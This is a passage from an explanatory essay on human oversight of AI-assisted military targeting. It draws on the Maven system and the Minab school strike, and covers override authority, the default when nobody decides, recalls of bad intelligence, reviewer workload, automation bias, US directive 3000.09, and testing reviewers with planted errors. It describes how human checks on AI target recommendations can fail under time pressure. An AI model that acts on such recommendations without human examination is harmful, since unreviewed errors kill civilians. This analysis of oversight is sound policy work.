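In the third row, the tool worked as designed and found four errors, but it made the list more dangerous than it was without the tool. The fourth row is much better, but judging by Skitka's students, people who have an aid don't usually watch the gauges as carefully as before. A practical compromise is to review everything flagged and a random sample of the rest, since errors in the sample would show what the tool misses.

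Even with the changes to Maven, the platform cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, The Yeshiva World notes, so somebody has to correct the original record there. Until they do, any other command that retrieves the site's entry from the database will receive the old label.

### What an override needs

An operator who finds an error then has to stop the system from acting on it. To do that, operators first need the authority to intervene, and they need to know they have it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the chain of command to name one person who is accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended force. This would settle who can approve an engagement. Any reviewer, including a junior imagery analyst, should also be able to pause one.

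A reviewer who doubts a label in the database needs an independent source and enough time to consult it. Without the source, the objection is only a hunch, and a commander under pressure may reasonably prefer the label.

The default when nobody decides is just as important. If a person must start each action, an unexamined target waits. The April 2026 doctrine describes this as current practice but expects a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring," NDTV reports. Suppose 1,000 strikes are due in a day and staff have time to examine 300. The other 700 would be delayed under the present rule, but under the future one they would go ahead unexamined unless the software held them back, even though staff have the same power to object in both cases.

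Waiting is a safe fallback when the target is a fixed building, because it will usually still be there the next day. Waiting is unsafe for a missile defence battery or a town below a failing dam, so the fallback has to be a small action that people can reverse, such as starting bomber engines or moving patients to a higher floor.

Finally, operators need a way to recall what has already gone out. They can retarget newer Tomahawk missiles in flight, so a correction that reaches them after launch may still be useful. Recalling information is often harder. In May 2002 the US Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice that an Iraqi defector, a major, had fabricated his information. His claim about mobile biological weapons laboratories still appeared in the national intelligence estimate that October and in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations the following February.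 A recall works only if the system records who received the report and which later reports relied on it. Even when officials know whom to reach, a recall can be slow. After Hawaii's false missile alert, the state took 38 minutes to send a correction.

Corrections also have to come from outside. When the monitoring group Airwars tried to report civilian casualties from the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026, it learned that US Southern Command had no mechanism for handling such reports, according to The Intercept (2026). The Pentagon referred the group to its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose staff it had cut while making more use of AI to reduce civilian harm. If reports of harm don't reach the people who maintain the target list, the same kind of error can stay on it.

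### How much time each check gets

US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, as Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that week. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is one target every 86 seconds. If each target needed a 20-minute check on the day, the work would take

1,000 × 20 minutes = 20,000 minutes

20,000 / 1,440 minutes in a day ≈ 14 reviewers working without pause

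With eight-hour shifts, the command would need 42 people, or 84 if two people had to check each target separately. The table repeats the calculation for two other rates. CSIS calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before Maven, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson says language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000.

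| Targets a day | Average time between targets | Reviewers needed around the clock | People on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 minutes | 2 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 | 42 |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 70 | 209 |

These figures are only an illustration, because staff prepare many targets long before a war, and reviewers normally look at fixed targets again a day or two before the strike. The final work in the Minab case was still rushed. The New Indian Express reports that diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the operation, and that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. If they had five days, nine people working eight-hour shifts could have spent 20 minutes on each target. Lack of time is therefore a weaker excuse than it appears from the first-day figure. The command needed a modest number of people with recent images and clear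 instructions to look for signs of civilian use.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has given figures that imply much less time. In remarks replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), he said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, while in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. That is 52 to 104 hours of work per target for Iraq, assuming 40-hour weeks, and about five minutes for Iran, assuming 12-hour days. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and he probably did not count the years of earlier work on the Iranian list. But if the software reused that work, somebody still had to check whether it was out of date.

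Even with enough time, people are poor at finding rare errors. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled airport X-rays. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. A reviewer who has approved 99 valid targets in a row faces a similar risk of missing an error in the hundredth. This is a reason to rotate reviewers and to let software choose the cases that need the closest look, provided that people also sample the rest.

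### Rules on human judgement

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. The directive does not quantify "appropriate" with a minimum review time or amount of evidence.

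The directive also does not cover decision-support systems such as Maven. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it applies to fully or partly autonomous weapons, but not to software that only analyses intelligence and recommends targets, because a person still makes the decision. They argue that the software has already shaped the decision by the time the person makes it. They want the directive to require careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage, as well as legal reviews of the software.

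On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September, but whether the Pentagon has issued a new version is unconfirmed. The memo calls for the "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), but it also tells agencies to adopt AI faster. In July, amid disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. An update limited to those definitions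 would still not cover Maven.

The April targeting doctrine applies to the staff who use Maven. It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. It also says AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but NDTV found that it provides none. Vetting the intelligence behind a target remains optional.

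The law of war sets a more general standard. The Pentagon's manual on it, revised in July 2023, tells commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military target. They must also take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military. Faster software arguably raises that standard, because when comparing old and new images takes seconds, it is feasible to do so for every target on a list.

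The EU's AI Act will impose more specific rules on civil agencies in Europe. It excludes military systems but covers software that sorts emergency calls or dispatches ambulances and fire crews. Once the rules for these high-risk systems take effect, the people overseeing them must be able to reject or reverse the output and stop the system, and the provider must help them stay aware of automation bias.

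### Whether approval under pressure is a real check

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote a March 2026 post on X by Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US Central Command: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Cooper added that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus said in October he believed a human had made the final decision on Minab. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target.

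Critics mostly accept that a person approves each strike, but doubt that the approval catches many errors. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that many analysts expect more errors as people get less time to review AI-derived targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the systems for human review of lethal decisions were underfunded. AP reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets in future, but only if people have good reason to be confident that it will strike where they intend.

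Albergotti's sources would object that slow human review failed too. Analysts had years to correct the Minab label and did not. This is a good reason not to assume that more time is enough, but it doesn't show that faster approval is better, because the people who approved the strike also missed the error.

Both sides could be partly right, because a final approval checks only the facts that the person approving can see and has time to weigh. A commander with 86 seconds can notice that friendly troops have moved too close or that the political situation has changed, but can't tell from a map symbol that a building became a school ten years ago.

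A military command could measure how well its reviewers catch errors at different speeds by adding wrong entries to a target list during exercises, such as a school with an old military label. Many airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and immediately tells screeners whether they found them. Exercises are safer for this test than a live campaign, where the software would have to block any strike on a planted entry. If reviewers caught 18 of 20 planted errors when they spent 20 minutes on each entry, and 3 of 20 when they spent 86 seconds, the command would know roughly how much protection its approvals provide at each pace.
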